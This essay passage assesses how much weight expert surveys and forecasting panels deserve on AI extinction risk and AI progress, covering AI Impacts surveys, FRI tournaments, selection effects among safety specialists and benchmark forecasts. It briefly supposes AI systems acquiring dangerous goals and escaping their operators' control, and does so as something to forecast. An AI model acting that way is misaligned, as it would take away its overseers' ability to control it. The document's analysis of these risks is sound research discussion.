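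A better argument is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. People with a long-standing fear of AI therefore can't be the reason for the 5%. But an estimate from a researcher who can't remember ever thinking about the subject is an unexamined opinion, and it deserves as little weight as one from a judge or an executive, despite her profession.

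AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents people who work at the leading AI companies, because it comes from conferences where those companies publish less than they used to. These employees know the most about the newest systems and also have the most to gain from them.

The answers also depend on wording. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2098. These dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. A generalist who defers to the researchers therefore has to choose between dates more than half a century apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported an even wider gap for the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

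On extinction, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions. The broadest asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. One narrower question covered only cases where humans couldn't control AI systems, and the other covered only the next 100 years. Because the broad question includes both of these possibilities, neither narrower question should get a higher answer. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the broad question but 10% for one of the narrower ones. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but a group with a firm view wouldn't produce this result.

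Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change in opinion can also double the median. In the latest survey, 51% of researchers across the three questions gave 10% or more. If a few of them had said 5% instead, the median would have been lower and the apparent rise since 2023 would have been much smaller.

Some critics suspect that people who say 5% mean something far smaller, since members of the public gave much lower figures when FRI asked for odds rather than percentages. The FAQ replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, and tenfold or hundredfold inflation would also make little sense for the many answers above 10%. A more serious problem is that respondents may not have been imagining extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024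 announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the questions also covered disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%.

### Building AI and foreseeing its effects

The surveys partly support Muehlhauser's impression that AI researchers had thought little about long-term effects, since only about 10% of respondents in 2023 described the effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Researchers also failed to foresee how fast their own field would advance. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, their forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 12 years closer. They were right to change their minds after seeing ChatGPT and its successors, but they would have needed a smaller correction if their work had given them reliable foresight.

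Technical people outside AI can also disagree widely about when a technology in or near their own field will arrive. Muehlhauser cites two polls, taken at physics conferences two years apart, that asked when there would be a useful quantum computer. At the earlier conference, 42% expected one in 10 to 25 years and nobody chose 50 to 100 years. At the later one, 22% chose 10 to 25 years and 21% chose 50 to 100. Polls like these may mostly reflect who came to the conference.

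FRI has since found that AI researchers' forecasts don't differ much from those of other informed people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters. *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the professions. Economists may be following what computer scientists say, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that AI researchers have no special insight. Still, if writing AI software gave people special insight into AI's future, one would expect their forecasts to differ from everyone else's.

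AI researchers have an obvious claim to authority on some parts of the question. Carlsmith's argument includes the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe. A researcher who has tried to build safe systems knows more about this than a banker or a diplomat, but has no similar advantage in judging whether governments would react in time.

### People who were worried before they began

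Specialists in AI risk study the whole question, and they are much more alarmed than most researchers in the surveys. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

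Alarmed people are also the most likely to choose this work. Suppose 20% of young researchers find AI frightening before they know the arguments, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to specialise in its dangers. The share of specialists who are frightened would then be

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%

even if studying the arguments never changed anyone's mind. A poll in which 71% of specialists were worried would in that case be no evidence at all about the danger.

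Public interviews add another selection effect. Irving's estimate comes from a video series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

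One reply is that these specialists are also the best informed. They know the arguments and have heard the objections many times, and those who work at AI companies can study systems that outsiders have never seen. People go into cancer research because they think cancer matters, and that is not usually treated as a reason to discount oncologists. But oncologists can point to patients who lived longer because of what they know. Specialists in AI risk have no such results, so outsiders need another way to separate what the specialists have learned from what they already believed.

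In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of extreme outcomes than those who had thought less. The difference is small, even though it includes both the effect of study and the effect of worried people choosing to study. This suggests that ordinary researchers who look into the subject don't usually reach estimates like Irving's. People who make it their career may learn something that casual readers miss, or they may have been unusual from the start. To find out, someone would have to survey students before they choose a specialism and again years later.

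Insiders also disagree widely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave odds of at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, while his former colleague Irving compared the odds to a coin toss. Some of the spread comes from different time frames and conditions. But if inside knowledge settled the question, people who have worked on the same problems at the same companies should agree more closely.

### Whether an expert field now exists

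In 2014, Muehlhauser found no credential for an expert on the effects of AGI. Today, an international group of researchers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, which reviews for governments what is known about the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. Several governments also have institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test new models. People can now make a career of this work inside a public body, so it is harder to say that nobody is responsible for studying the question.

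But to count as the experts on a question, a group also needs a record of answering similar questions better than outsiders. A literature review can be excellent without providing such a record, because it summarises other people's findings and makes few predictions that anyone can score. An institute that tests models has a stronger claim to expertise on questions such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. It could build a record by publishing predictions of what the next models will do. But it has no more feedback than anyone else on whether AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

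The experts also don't yet agree on what they are measuring. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. But the researchers' examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad natural disaster can cost that much. The 85% figure is hundreds of times higher than the 0.3% median that the experts on FRI's panel gave for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, but most of that difference probably comes from how each study defined a catastrophe.

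A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay also suggested comparing the accuracy of the founders of new research fields with that of people who worked in the same fields decades later. If founders usually had to revise their models radically, people studying AI risk should expect the same, and should spend their time testing their models before acting on them. Nobody in the discussion offered data. The suggestion still seems sensible for a field this young, and it is a reason to treat the field's members as the best people to ask, but not yet as authorities who can settle the question.

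### Forecasts from 2022 that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions on AI, climate technology and weapons had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how the groups did on them. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests for language models (contest mathematics, exams in many subjects, and questions about long texts) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

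| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Dividing one column by the other gives likelihood ratios of about 2 to 4 in their favour, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. That figure overstates the evidence because the outcomes are not independent. Nearly all of them follow from language models improving faster than people expected, so the evidence is closer to that from one question than from four.

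The experts' lead on AI may reflect a tendency to be optimistic about the technology they study rather than superior knowledge of it. Experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

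Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The small gaps between the most and least accurate groups weren't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score matched about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

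### The panels of 2025 and 2026

A newer comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members had already seen what language models could do. In late 2025, the institute asked them how well the best AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

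A reader's comment makes this result a little less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When FRI asked the question, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was a clear improvement on any single earlier model but a smaller step beyond their combined total. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, and AI reached the level they forecast for 2030 about five years early.

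In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast what the record for METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives each group's median forecast.

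| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year by which the record has a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast for the whole year. The experts' median will be exactly right only if the record grows by about a tenth in the remaining seven months, after doubling in under three weeks. The experts' and superforecasters' medians will therefore probably be too low as well.

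On AI benchmarks, results have repeatedly been higher than these panels' median forecasts. One such miss isn't a sign of bias, since half of all outcomes should be higher than a good forecaster's median, but repeated misses in the same direction may be. Anyone using these panels to judge how fast AI will improve should shift the estimates upwards, while remembering that FRI picks out striking results for its summaries and that the questions overlap.

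Superforecasters seem to have learned more from the surprises than experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, FRI twice asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the two groups are now close. If AGI arrives this century, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. By 2026, specialists had lost most of whatever advantage they had in 2022 in forecasting the pace of AI.

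The meaning of such a panel's forecast depends on exactly what the panel was asked. For one question, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had panellists predict what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the first report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. This was a mistake, because a forecaster could be 90% sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. A reader known as titotal criticised the error and FRI corrected it, according to the comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

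### Elites who have not been scored

The executives, ministers and former presidents who have spoken about AI mostly gave opinions that nobody can score as right or wrong. The same is true of newer surveys. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the views of 111 national security professionals on what AI can do and on the risk of losing control of it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents them as the people responsible for national security. Their opinions are useful for predicting what governments will do, but a survey of attitudes can't show whether such people predict AI well.

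The economists, policy specialists and industry people on FRI's panel are probably the closest thing to an elite with a scored record on AI. They were chosen for their standing and knowledge, their forecasts can be checked later, and their answers are similar to the computer scientists'. If no broader elite has such a record, someone who defers to elites on AI must rely on evidence from other subjects, where officials and executives were badly overconfident. She would then have no reason to prefer a minister's guess about the pace of AI to the panel's median, though she might still prefer the minister's view on whether a frightened government would shut down a profitable industry.

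### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but that doesn't prove they are also underestimating its danger. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked its panel in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 2.4%. When FRI told them to assume rapid progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled, which suggests how much underestimating progress could lower a forecaster's estimate of the danger.

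Let C be the catastrophe and F rapid progress. Then

P(C) = P(C | F) × P(F) + P(C | not-F) × P(not-F)

The superforecasters' P(C) is 2.4%, and their P(C | F) is about 4.8%. If rapid progress were certain, P(F) would be 1, and their estimate would rise to about 4.8% and the experts' to about 10%. Correcting every mistake about the pace of AI would therefore bring neither group near Irving's 50%. They differ from him mostly over what would happen once powerful AI existed, and olympiad medals and programming tests provide no direct evidence about that.

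Two people who foresaw rapid AI progress can disagree completely about its danger. Both may have thought AI would probably win the olympiad medal, while one expected it to go on to cure diseases and the other expected it to escape human control. The medal is therefore little evidence for one theory over the other. Someone who predicted the medal and also predicts extinction has earned credit only for the prediction about progress.

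Forecasting catastrophe also takes different skills from forecasting a benchmark. A benchmark forecaster can extend a series of past scores and finds out within months whether she was right. Forecasting catastrophe requires judging whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals, whether anyone will notice in time, and whether people could contain the damage, with no past case to learn from. The no-change rule, which individual forecasters failed to beat on the resolved questions, doesn't help here because it would always predict no catastrophe.

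The superforecasters' errors about AI capabilities are still some evidence against their low estimates of catastrophe. If they underestimated AI because they habitually assume that the world changes slowly, the same habit may lower their estimates of catastrophe even when FRI tells them to assume rapid progress. Their recent forecasts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger impact, yet their 2.4% estimate is close to the roughly 2% that the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022. The experts' estimate has fallen from 12% to 5%, but the newer panel includes economists and policy specialists whom the tournament didn't count as AI specialists, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

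Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was not linked to their views on long-term risk, but this result is hard to interpret because many of the questions were about hydrogen, weapons and other subjects besides AI. Comparing the risk estimates of people who were accurate about AI in particular would be more useful. Forecasts of events between a benchmark result and a catastrophe would be better still, such as how often AI systems will escape their operators' control in a given year, how long companies will take to notice, and whether governments will respond. A group that predicted these well would have shown skill at the steps on which specialists and generalists disagree.
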